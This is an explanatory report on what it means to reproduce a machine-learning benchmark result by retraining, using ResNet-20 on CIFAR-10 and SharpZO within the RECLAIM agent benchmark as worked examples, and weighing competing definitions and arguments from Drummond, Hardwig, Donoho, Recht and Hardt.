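# Reproducing a published machine-learning result by retraining on the same data

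## What counts as reproducing a machine-learning result

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Most papers in the field report experiments in which researchers propose a method, build a model with it and score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers that many research groups share so that they can compare scores. Reproducing the result loosely means getting it again, but researchers disagree about how much of the original work somebody has to redo before the word applies. The disagreement matters in practice because one check on a paper can succeed where another fails.

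### From training pictures to a test score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes image classifiers small enough to follow from start to finish. It introduced residual networks, or ResNets, and tested several of them on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. The model learns from 50,000 of these pictures, called the training set. The other 10,000, called the test set, are used only to measure it.

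The smallest of the networks, ResNet-20, has twenty layers and amounts to one long formula. It takes in pixel values and produces ten numbers, one per class; the class with the largest number is the network's answer. The formula contains about 270,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. At each training step, the program takes a batch of 128 training pictures, compares the network's answers with the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the answers. It repeats this step 64,000 times, using about 8.2 million pictures in total, or about 164 passes through a training set of 50,000.

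A training recipe consists of the settings, code, data preparation, software and hardware. The settings, or hyperparameters, include the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" started its CIFAR-10 training with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by 10 after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. It also padded each training image with four pixels on every side, cut out a random 32-by-32-pixel square and sometimes mirrored it, so that the model trained on different versions of the same image.

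The result also depends on chance, through the initial weights, the order of the images and the random crops. The program draws all of these from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Training the same network in the same way with a different seed gives different weights and usually a slightly different score. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports five runs of its 110-layer network, with a best error of 6.43%, a mean of 6.61% and a standard deviation of 0.16 points. For ResNet-20 it gives a single figure and no spread.

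To decide when training should stop, "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" held out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set, trained on the other 45,000, and set the schedule based on the validation results. If the test set had been used instead, the final score would have partly reflected that choice. This is a form of leakage, which occurs when information about the test answers gets into training or model selection. The paper leaves it somewhat unclear whether the networks in its results table were then trained on 45,000 images or all 50,000, so anyone retraining ResNet-20 has to choose one.

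After training, the network classified each test picture once. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a score, was test error, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of pictures. ResNet-20's test error was 8.75%, or 875 mistakes in 10,000 pictures. That figure is a benchmark result, a score for a trained model on a fixed test set under a stated metric.

The paper's argument also rests on a comparison with a baseline, the simpler method that the new one has to beat. This baseline was a "plain" network with the same depth, width and number of weights but without the shortcut connections that carry a signal past a pair of layers. Deep plain networks got worse with more layers, and at 110 layers their error was above 60%. A sceptical reader might therefore want to check the number (8.75%) or the comparison (residual networks beat plain ones at depth), and one may be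 reproducible even if the other is not.

### The ladder of checks

At the lowest level, the reader accepts the paper's reported 8.75% on trust, and nobody repeats any of the work.

Recomputing the score from saved outputs takes a little more effort. If the authors have published the 10,000 labels that their network produced, anyone can compare them with the correct ones in seconds and see whether 875 are wrong. This check repeats only the counting, so it can catch an error in the arithmetic or the results table but nothing that went wrong earlier.

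Re-scoring starts one stage further back. Someone else loads the weights the authors released and runs the network over the test pictures again. The weights, the test set and everything that went into the training stay fixed, while the answers and the count are new. The checker still has to prepare the pictures as the authors did. They subtracted the average value at each pixel before feeding a picture in, and a network trained on such pictures may do badly on raw ones.

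The next kind of reproduction is rerunning the original training code. An outsider takes the code, the settings and the same training pictures, runs the training and gets new weights, which then need scoring. How much this differs from the original run depends on the hardware, the software and the random seed. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, sees "little if any value" in a second person running the same program on the same hardware, and compares it to someone else pushing a button. A different computer with different supporting software introduces at least some variation, and a different seed introduces more. A rerun with a new seed may not fit the official terminology. Zilberman and Moore, in *Thoughts about Artifact Badging*, describe a check in computer-networking research that kept the original set-up but changed seeds and other parameters, and they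 could not place it under either of the two terms that their professional society offered at the time.

In a reimplementation, the checker uses the same data but writes new code from the paper's description and trains new weights. Differences such as training on 45,000 pictures instead of 50,000 start to matter here. Gundersen mentions a team that tried to match the results of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found that the first paper left out several details the team needed. A partial reimplementation is also possible. If the original researchers share everything, a checker can rewrite one piece, such as the data preparation, keep the rest, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

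Replication on new data keeps only the conclusion fixed and changes the training data, the test data or both. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) replaced the test images. They followed the original labelling instructions to collect about 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 came, and closely matched the original mix of subjects within each class. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete, then scored 30 models on it, using code published by others for all the deep networks.

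A 110-layer ResNet classified 93.5% of the original test pictures correctly. Its 6.5% error falls between the best run and the mean reported in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, so the result was reproduced almost exactly on the old test set. On the new pictures, the same network got 85.2% right. The ranking of the models held up much better than their scores. It changed little, and the same model came first on both test sets. There were small reversals lower down, such as a 32-layer ResNet edging past a 44-layer one, but with only 2,000 new pictures each score has a margin of error of more than a percentage point either way, and that reversal is well within it. Whether this counts as a successful reproduction depends on the claim being tested. The claim that one network beats another mostly held up on the new pictures, but the 93.5% figure did not hold up as a measure of how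 well the network recognises pictures of this kind.

"Ladder" is a slightly misleading word for these checks, because code and data can change separately. Recht and colleagues replaced the test pictures and left the training set alone. Another team might keep the authors' code and give it new training data. Gundersen deals with this by sorting checks according to what the checker takes from the authors:

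- R1: the text of the paper only
- R2: text and code
- R3: text and data
- R4: text, code and data

Under this scheme, rerunning the original code on CIFAR-10 is R4, and reimplementing the method on CIFAR-10 is R3. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), a review that adopts the scheme, describes a trade-off in which R4 gives the strongest reproducibility and the weakest generality, and R1 gives the reverse.

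### One act, several names

Much of the trouble with the vocabulary comes from two traditions that used the same words before machine-learning researchers needed them.

One usage of the term began with Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist whose group processed seismic recordings by computer. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) put a button in a figure's caption that recalculated the figure from its data, parameters and programs. Verifying a document meant deleting its figures, rebuilding them and checking whether they had come back, a job so mechanical that "a clerk can do it". Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, describes the usage that grew out of this, in which *reproducing* means running the same software on the same input and getting the same results, and *replicating* means writing new software from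 the published description and getting results that are similar enough.

The other tradition is that of laboratory measurement. In analytical chemistry, repeatability is the precision that one person gets by repeating a measurement in quick succession with the same glassware, and reproducibility is the precision across different people in different laboratories who use the same method. Plesser quotes the textbook relation between them:

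s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, s_L² is the variance added by differences between laboratories, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. For a classifier, s_r would correspond roughly to the run-to-run variation of one recipe on one machine, and s_L to the variation added by a second team's code, libraries and hardware. To a chemist, then, reproducibility involves changed conditions, whereas Claerbout wanted to keep them the same.

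The terminology came into conflict within machine learning in 2009, when Chris Drummond used "replicability" in a workshop paper for what computational scientists had been calling reproducibility. Barba (2018), who catalogued the usage of several dozen publications in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, thinks this was the first direct swap and is unimpressed by Drummond's reasons for it. Plesser prefers Drummond's usage because it matches that of the experimental sciences.

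In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists that publishes journals and conference papers, adopted its initial definitions for the badges it awards to papers whose results someone has checked. *Repeatability* meant that the same team got the result again with the same set-up. *Replicability* meant that a different team got it with the authors' own artifacts, which are the code, data and other digital objects behind the paper. *Reproducibility* meant that a different team got it with artifacts it had developed independently.

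In 2020 the ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) attributes the change to a recommendation from the National Information Standards Organization to bring the terms into line with other sciences. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 count as version 1.0, and later ones as version 1.1. A "Results Replicated" badge therefore means that the checkers used the authors' artifacts if it is version 1.0, but that they did without them if it is version 1.1. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the archived page for version 1.0, mixes the two sets of meanings, using the new ones in its list of terms and the old ones in its badge definitions.

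*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. Read strictly, neither definition covers a reimplementation on CIFAR-10, where the data are the same but the code is new. Other careful definitions have a similar gap. Plesser recounts that Patil and colleagues, who tried to define the terms formally, found a case in which an independent group had recovered the original results with new code, and had to concede that it did not match their own definition of reproducibility.

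Gundersen makes no distinction between reproducing and replicating. He calls a result reproducible if other people can redo the experiment from whatever documentation the original team shared and reach the same conclusions. If the original team redoes the experiment, he calls it repeatability. He separates three degrees of agreement, illustrated here with ResNet-20. The result is *outcome reproducible* if the new network gives every test picture the same label as the old one did, including the 875 that the old one got wrong. Nobody can establish this unless the original team shared its outputs. The result is *analysis reproducible* if the labels differ but the same calculation of test error leads to the same conclusion, for instance that residual networks beat plain ones. It is *interpretation reproducible* if the analysis also differs but still leads to the same conclusion. Gundersen's later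 essay, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, illustrates this last degree with a classifier of cats and dogs, where the second team uses a different statistical test from the first.

Using a new seed makes outcome reproducibility almost impossible for a network like this one. The result could still meet the standard for analysis reproducibility with a new error of 8.9%, as long as the comparison with the plain network came out the same way. The scheme is harder to apply when a paper's conclusion is the number itself, because somebody has to decide how close the new number must be.

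*What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) proposes newer definitions specific to machine learning. It calls checks that use the original code and data *dependent reproducibility* and reimplementations *independent reproducibility*. Both require the checker to examine whether the experiment was correct. An outsider who reruns the original code without this examination has achieved only "external repeatability".

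Suppose, then, that an outside team trains ResNet-20 on the original CIFAR-10 training set, looks critically at what it is running and gets a matching score. The name for what it has done depends on whose code it used and whose definitions it follows:

| Definitions | Team runs the authors' code | Team writes its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout's, as Plesser gives them | reproduction | replication |
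| National Academies | reproduction | neither term fits |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replication | reproduction |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduction | replication |
| Gundersen | reproduction, type R4 | reproduction, type R3 |
| Desai and colleagues | dependent reproducibility | independent reproducibility |

The ACM entries for a team with its own code apply to a public dataset made by someone other than the authors, such as CIFAR-10. The ACM counts input datasets as artifacts, so if the authors had collected the images, a team that trained on them would be using the authors' artifacts even if it wrote all its own code.

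Because people disagree about what "reproduce" and "replicate" mean, it seems safer to name each act specifically. *Re-scoring* here means running the authors' released model on the test set again, with no new training. *Independent retraining* means that people other than the authors train a new model on the same training data, with or without the authors' code, and evaluate it. If they write the code from scratch using the paper, the retraining is also a *reimplementation*. *Replication on new data* tests the same conclusion with different training or test data. This report uses "reproduce" loosely to mean getting a result again.

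"Independent" can describe who does the work or whether they rely on the authors' code. Gundersen uses it to describe the people. Edward Raff, who spent eight years implementing published algorithms from scratch, uses it in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020) for results that he could obtain without the authors' code. He excluded from his count any paper where looking at the released code might have biased his attempt. "Independent retraining" guarantees only that different people did the work, so a report of a retraining also has to state whose code they ran.

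## Why retrain instead of trusting the reported number

Re-scoring an image classifier takes minutes, and if the error count matches the paper's, the published number is correct for that model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to install the model. But most papers make a larger claim, which re-scoring does very little to test.

### From a model to a method

Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, sums up the successful machine-learning paper as "Y is predictable from X by Method M". For ResNet-20, X is a picture, Y is its label and M is a way of building and training networks. The score is meant to persuade people that M is worth using. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new algorithm is now justified largely by whether it beats the best earlier results on a relevant benchmark.

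A figure such as ResNet-20's 8.75% can therefore support two different claims:

- **Model claim:** these particular weights make 875 mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures.
- **Method claim:** training a ResNet-20 as the paper describes, on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, gives an error of about 8.75%.

Re-scoring released weights can confirm that the model reaches the reported number. To conclude that the method produces that result, a reader has to assume that the weights came from the described recipe and data with nothing added, and that another training run would give a similar number. If the paper also says that the method beats a baseline, the reader has to assume that the comparison was fair. Re-scoring can't test any of these assumptions because it starts from the finished weights.

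Unreported training data is the simplest way for a paper's claim about its method to be wrong while its claim about the trained model is right. Suppose a team trains on the 50,000 official pictures plus several thousand from elsewhere, and its paper mentions only the 50,000. Anyone who re-scores the trained model gets the published number, and the weights contain no readable list of the training data that would reveal the extra pictures. An outsider who retrains on the official pictures alone gets a worse number and has a reason to ask why. With language models, outsiders often can't do this because they have no list of the training data. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, complains that even researchers who take a model with open weights and train it further can learn only so much, "because you have no idea what the training corpus is".

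A lucky seed can make a reported score misleading even when nobody hides anything. If the team behind the 110-layer ResNet had reported only the best of its five runs and released those weights, every re-scoring would have returned an error of 6.43%, although a typical run does 0.18 points worse. If scores from different seeds follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of twenty about 1.87. With that network's standard deviation of 0.16 points, picking the best run improves the score by about 0.19 points with five runs and 0.30 with twenty, which is enough to show a small improvement where none exists. Desai and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which 16 training runs of a small network, LeNet5, all with the same settings, produced accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

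Retraining can also reveal steps that the paper leaves out. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, recalls the older practice of sharing some code and data and leaving the remaining details in the text. People who tried to reproduce such work kept finding undocumented steps and decisions made by hand. For instance, someone watching a training run might lower the learning rate when progress stalls, or go back to an earlier save when the run goes wrong. These interventions improve the final weights but are not in the script, so rerunning the script exposes them. To find a step that is in the script but missing from the paper, the checker has to read the code, or write new code and see the score fall short. Raff explains in The Gradient that this is one reason he avoids using authors' code. If nobody can get the result without it, the paper may have failed to capture what made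 the method work. The code may even contain a bug that improves the result.

A weakened baseline is harder to catch. An improvement is the difference between two scores, so a team can enlarge it by making its own method look better or the baseline look worse. Desai and colleagues point to a 2017 study of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, that found a wide range of published results for the same baseline algorithms. A team can compare its method with one of the low results. It can also spend weeks tuning its own method and only an afternoon tuning the baseline. Suppose a paper reports 6.6% error for the new method and 7.2% for the baseline, but an outsider who tunes the baseline just as carefully gets it down to 6.7%. The improvement shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points, yet re-scoring both released models would have returned exactly the reported figures. Retraining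 helps here only if the checker tunes the baseline afresh, because reusing the original settings reproduces the handicap.

### What a success or a failure is worth

A small calculation gives a feel for how far one retraining should change a reader's mind. All the figures in it are invented. Call a claim *sound* if the method, as the paper describes it, earns the reported score without leakage. Suppose that 70 of every 100 published claims are sound, and that a retraining succeeds for 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. If outsiders retrain all 100, then:

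- of the 70 sound claims, 56 succeed and 14 fail;
- of the 30 unsound claims, 3 succeed and 27 fail.

There are 59 successes, and 56 of them belong to sound claims. There are 41 failures, and 14 of those belong to sound claims as well. In the notation of probability:

P(sound | success) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 95%

P(sound | failure) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 34%

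A reader who began at 70% should therefore move up to about 95% after a success and down to about 34% after a failure. Success is the stronger evidence, because it is eight times as common for sound claims as for unsound ones (80% against 10%), while failure is only four and a half times as common for unsound claims as for sound ones (90% against 20%). The drop is larger than the rise only because 70% leaves little room above it. A reader who accepts every claim that passes will be wrong about one time in twenty, and one who rejects every claim that fails will be wrong about one time in three.

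In this example, a failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one because a sound claim can fail for many reasons. The paper may omit a setting, the checker may make a mistake, or a software library may have changed. An unsound claim passes only under more specific conditions, such as another lucky run or data leakage that survives retraining.

Raff's experience suggests that the innocent reasons for a failed reproduction are common. He reports in The Gradient that he emailed 50 authors to ask how to reproduce their results. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but with only 1 of the other 24. It seems unlikely that nearly all the papers by silent authors were wrong and nearly all the others right, so most of those 23 failures were probably due more to missing information than to wrong claims. Wrong claims may still have played a part, since an author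 who knows that a result is shaky has less reason to answer.

The calculation is sensitive to the kind of check and to how well the authors documented their work. The table keeps the starting point of 70% and varies the other figures, which are again invented:

| Check | Succeeds if sound | Succeeds if unsound | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | 99% | 95% | 71% | 32% |
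| Retraining with the authors' code | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Retraining, as in the example | 80% | 10% | 95% | 34% |
| The same, for a badly documented paper | 40% | 10% | 90% | 61% |

A successful re-scoring raises the reader's confidence in a claim by one percentage point, because nearly every claim passes, sound or not. Bad documentation reduces the value of a failed retraining much more than that of a successful one. A checker who has to guess half the settings and still gets the score learns almost as much as they would with good documentation, but one who misses the score learns very little.

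The row for the authors' code reverses the pattern, with failure being stronger evidence than success. Rerunning the code repeats many of the flaws in the original work, so a success adds little evidence. A failure is harder to explain away because the checker did not have to guess at anything.

Further attempts help if they are independent. In the original example, a second team's failure would lower the reader's confidence from 34% to about 10%. But if both teams guessed the same missing setting wrong, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

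### Two meanings of "standard"

Calling retraining the standard for a benchmark claim could mean that retraining would settle the claim, or that researchers routinely retrain to check such claims. People easily confuse these two meanings, but the evidence for them is very different.

There is a good case for retraining as a way to settle a claim if the checker uses several seeds and a properly tuned baseline, and preferably does not rely entirely on the authors' code. Even then, in the example above, there is still about a one in twenty chance that the claim is unsound.

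The case for retraining as a routine check is much weaker. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a field in which researchers experiment freely and only the benchmark moderates what they do. A benchmark in this sense ranks scores that authors usually produce themselves. Large conferences ask authors to fill in checklists about their experiments, which falls far short of having someone else repeat them.

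### Drummond: vary the experiment

Drummond (2009), writing from within machine learning, sharply criticized repetition as a way of settling claims. His paper, *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, responded to a growing consensus that authors should submit all their code and data with their papers. His main example was a journal article with sixteen authors, which held that reproducibility would be "quite easy to achieve" if researchers shared the full code. Drummond called this mere replicability, by which he meant repeating an experiment while avoiding changes. He argued that reproducibility requires changes, and that "one should replicate the result not the experiment".

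Drummond uses the speed of light as an example. In 1671 Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's own motion and its interaction with its moons. Watching Io again would not have changed their minds, because those explanations would have fitted the new observations equally well. Most were convinced more than fifty years later, when Bradley discovered an apparent shift in the positions of stars, which a finite speed of light could explain and which had nothing to do with Jupiter. Drummond concludes that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more power it has. By this rule, an exact repeat is the weakest reproduction. Its main use would be to catch fraud, which he did not think common enough to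 justify the extra work for authors and reviewers or the distrust it would create.

Much of this is right about rerunning the authors' code. With the invented figures above, a successful rerun raised the reader's confidence only from 70% to 79%. Desai and colleagues rank the checks much as Drummond does. They would generally give precedence to the finding from a deliberately varied experiment over one from a closer repeat when the two conflict.

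The analogy with the speed of light is limited, because a benchmark score depends on its dataset, whereas sound experiments with stars and with moons must find the same speed. The 110-layer ResNet did markedly worse on Recht and colleagues' new test pictures, but this did not show that anybody had made a mistake the first time. Replicating a result therefore makes much more sense for a conclusion such as "residual networks beat plain ones at depth" than for a number.

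Experiments that change the original setup are also hard to interpret when they fail. If a team tries residual networks on medical scans and finds no advantage, the original result may have been wrong, or it may hold for small photographs but not for scans. Retraining on the original data would distinguish between these explanations.

Drummond also seems to have focused on the wrong problem. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had shared their complete code and data. Four contained errors, the same four that claimed machine learning did better than logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. All the errors were forms of leakage, and nobody could have inferred any of them from the papers' text. This is a good argument for sharing code, even in a field without fraud. It is a weaker argument for repetition, because the investigators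 found the errors by reading the code and then redid the analysis with corrections. Rerunning the four programs unchanged would probably have reproduced the published scores.

Drummond later went further, arguing that reproducibility in the form its supporters proposed had never been an essential part of science, and that the effort it demanded would not serve any discipline well. A reply, *Reproducible Research* (2012), more or less accepted all four of his objections but reached the opposite conclusion. This suggests the two sides disagree more about whether a repeat is worth the effort than about what it can prove.

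### Hardwig: science runs on testimony

A philosophical argument by Hardwig (1985) bears on whether retraining could ever be routine. In *Epistemic Dependence*, he asks what entitles a person to believe a claim without having the evidence for it. He answers that B can have good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are that A is competent and has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig thinks a person who refused to believe anything on these terms would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

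Scientists also rely on one another for results they have not checked themselves. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group of 40 physicists and technicians then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. No one could have repeated the work alone, and repeating it would have been pointless because one participant expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. Hardwig writes that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments "unless the experiment is important and something seems fishy about it".

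Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites *The role of trust in knowledge* (1991) for the point that much scientific knowledge is possible only through teamwork, because gathering and analysing the evidence would take any single scientist too long or cost too much. The same is true of the largest machine-learning models, and a reader who refused to believe any score without retraining would have to ignore most of the field.

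Hardwig's argument still allows for retraining. His remark about important and fishy experiments is a reasonable rule for deciding which results to check. He also says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a hundred later papers cite one benchmark score, they may all depend on a single training run, in which case the citations add no evidence for the score. An independent retraining provides a second source of evidence.

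Hardwig also treats experts differently from laypeople. He thinks bias and bad faith matter less among peers because "they will be found out." Peers can test each other's arguments, whereas a layperson can only accept or reject them. On this account, a layperson's trust in a published score is reasonable partly because other specialists could expose a bad one. That trust is harder to justify when the specialists lack the data, code or computing power to check the score.

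Retraining still requires trust. Someone who retrains ResNet-20 relies on the people who labelled the CIFAR-10 images and those who wrote the software library. Everyone else has to take the retrainer's word for the new score, but the retrainer has less at stake in the result.

### Donoho, Recht and Hardt: the field already checks itself

Other writers think machine learning has found its own routine for reproducing results, and that it works. Donoho calls it frictionless reproducibility. It combines shared data, shared code that other people can run in full, and challenges, in which a leaderboard ranks competitors by their score on a public dataset. When a researcher posts a new top score with its code, others can start running the experiment within minutes. They change something, try to beat the score and post their own version. Nobody sets out to audit the original, but people who try to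 build on a method that does not work find out quickly. Donoho credits this loop, more than any particular invention, with the speed of recent progress in AI.

Donoho says that researchers need to share all three ingredients: data, code and a target. Entrants in the Netflix Prize, for example, shared data and a target but generally didn't share code. He warns that in contests like that, the winning "method" may be a set of random tweaks that scored best because of noise.

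Recht, who led the work on new CIFAR-10 test pictures, agrees with a commenter on his blog that machine-learning papers have become advertisements for pull requests (proposed changes to shared software). On this view, readers do not need 90 pages of proofs and robustness checks because they can try the code and decide for themselves. Recht is hostile to significance tests and error bars, which he thinks would have held the field back. He would require only stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

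Neither is really arguing against retraining. Where code and data are open, running someone else's full experiment often means retraining the model, and they argue that this happens without anyone organising it. Meeting Recht's one requirement would give a retrainer most of what they need.

The routine still has gaps. People who build on a method mostly run the authors' code, and success with that kind of retraining is the weakest evidence. Those who cannot get the method to work tend to move on without publishing the failure. Much work also lacks one of the three ingredients. In a comment under *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), a blog post on Donoho's article and the replies to it, a reader calls the argument naive about the commercial reasons for keeping code secret and the rules that protect medical and educational data.

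Hidden test sets are another safeguard against misleading scores. On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, entrants can follow a public ranking while they work, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final order. An entrant who has tuned a model to the public ranking should therefore drop in the final one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence that such tuning was a serious problem. But a hidden test set, like re-scoring, measures only finished models, so it cannot reveal a lucky seed or a neglected baseline.

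Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, defends them on narrower grounds. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he grants most of the usual complaints and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised keeping test sets locked away. Machine-learning researchers instead put them on the internet and reused them for years, yet the model rankings held up. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, and ImageNet rankings carry over well to many other datasets. Absolute scores do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

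If Hardt is right, retraining only the new model and comparing its score with the published one may check the less important half of the paper. It would be better to retrain the baseline too and see whether the two models keep their order. Hardt's evidence also depends on retraining. Its most striking part comes from *ImageNot* (2024), which built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible while matching its size, then trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, which re-scoring released weights could not have shown.

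Hardt does not extend his defence to current language models without changes. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. One problem is that these models learn from huge collections of web text, so evaluators neither know nor control how much test-like material each one has already seen. Hardt's essay compares the models to two students, the worse of whom may simply have crammed harder for the exam. His remedy is to give every model the same further training on material for the task before testing them. This takes far less computation than training from scratch, but it repeats only the last stage of training and doesn't explain how the models gained the abilities they already had.

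## Choosing the claim and setting the pass mark

The main results table in *SharpZO* (2025), a paper on adapting image classifiers, contains 132 scores. Few outsiders have the resources to reproduce more than one or two of them. Before training, they have to pick a score to aim for, find the comparison that makes it interesting, and set a pass mark, the rule for when a new result counts as matching the published one.

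### Turning a paper into a target

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had to choose a claim and set a pass mark for each of 100 papers in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own. Each task is to reproduce one result from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Before any agent started, the team fixed a "match target" for every paper. This was the reported configuration that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim, together with its score. Papers tend to lead with their largest model or their full set of benchmarks, but a smaller experiment often tests the same idea.

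SharpZO is one of the 100. It starts from CLIP, an existing model that matches pictures with text, and leaves CLIP's weights alone. It learns only a short "prompt", a string of numbers that goes in front of the input. Learning such numbers normally requires a backward pass through the network to work out which way to move each of them. SharpZO manages with forward passes alone, and its authors claim that it beats other methods with the same restriction. RECLAIM's target for it looks like this:

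| Field | Entry for SharpZO |
|---|---|
| Configuration | CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, 16 training pictures per class, SharpZO with stated settings |
| Metric | test accuracy |
| Value | 79.42% |
| Scope | the test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures in ten classes |
| Kind of match | point estimate (land near the value) |

It must be possible to get the value by running the configuration and measuring the metric over the specified scope. RECLAIM's instructions include two examples of targets that fail this test. One pairs a setting that cannot speed a program up much with a reported speed-up of 2.37 times, and the other pairs a run on ImageNet alone with an average over 19 benchmarks. Both mistakes are easy to make when the number comes from a paper's abstract and the settings come from its appendix.

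Choosing a configuration to reproduce means weighing how long it takes to run against the size of the lead it shows. SharpZO's timing table gives 12.7 minutes for EuroSAT on one graphics processor, but only 2.6 minutes for DTD, a set of texture photographs on which SharpZO's lead over the best competing method was nearly as large. Both times were measured only up to an accuracy that all the methods could reach, so neither is the time for a full training run. A configuration that runs quickly can still be a useless target. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, SharpZO led by 0.12 percentage points, which would be very hard to tell from chance.

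RECLAIM's target for SharpZO leaves out the comparison with other methods. SharpZO's score of 79.42% on EuroSAT is meaningful only relative to the best rival, ZIP, which scored 74.19%, so the claim there rests on a gain of 5.23 points. That gain depends on which of the table's two ZIP scores is used. The ZIP paper reported 64.60% under a tight limit on queries to the model, while the SharpZO paper reported 74.19% after rerunning ZIP with a larger query budget. The rerun is the fairer baseline on EuroSAT and the harder one to beat.

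On a dataset of flower pictures, however, the ZIP rerun scored 73.00%, below both the official ZIP result of 92.30% and SharpZO's 88.02%. The paper's statement that SharpZO beats ZIP on all 11 datasets with this encoder therefore holds only against the rerun. A third method, BBT, had a higher average over the 11 datasets than either version of ZIP, which cuts SharpZO's lead from 4.7 points to 3.2. Someone retraining SharpZO should record which baseline they mean, whose number they are using and what budget it had.

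The target and the pass mark should be set before the first run, because with 132 scores to choose from and several seeds to try, something will probably match. RECLAIM's team froze its targets on 13 July 2026 and its grading rules three days later. Under those rules, the grader may not loosen a pass mark after seeing a result. One person checking one paper can get much the same protection by recording the target and the pass mark in a dated file.

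### Matching a number or matching a comparison

In RECLAIM, 62 of the 100 targets are point estimates. Another 21 require the method to beat a stated baseline, and 14 require it to clear a threshold. One target is the size of an improvement, one is a range, and the team left one unclassified. If a paper states a tolerance for its point estimate, RECLAIM uses it. Otherwise the new score must be within a relative 5% of the published value, which for SharpZO means between 75.4% and 83.4%.

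That is a generous band. A run that scored 75.5% would pass with only a quarter of the gain over ZIP. On Food-101, ZIP's own score would pass as a reproduction of SharpZO's.

The width of the band also depends on whether the paper reports error or accuracy. ResNet-20's published error on CIFAR-10 is 8.75%, and 5% of that is 0.44 points, so a new error between 8.31% and 9.19% would pass. The same result expressed as accuracy is 91.25%, and 5% of that is 4.56 points, so any error between 4.2% and 13.3% would pass. The much deeper ResNet-110 would then count as a successful reproduction of ResNet-20.

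RECLAIM's rules do not allow the 5% band for comparisons, because a method can score within 5% of its baseline and still lose to it. Instead, the method has to beat its baseline by any margin, and the rules give 41% against 40% as an example of a pass. This also seems too lenient, because a method that is no better than its baseline will come out ahead about half the time if each is run once. For claims about the size of an improvement, RECLAIM compares the new gain with the claimed one, which is a much harder test.

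In RECLAIM's defence, it had to apply one set of rules to 100 papers, many of which give no usable measure of spread. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge the drawback. In 76 of their 400 runs, an agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, and they cannot tell how many of those misses the agent caused and how many came from seeds or hardware. Someone checking a single paper can do better by measuring the variation.

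### How much scores vary between runs

A published score is usually one draw from the range of scores its training recipe can produce. The spread of that range, called run-to-run variation, limits how strict a pass mark can sensibly be.

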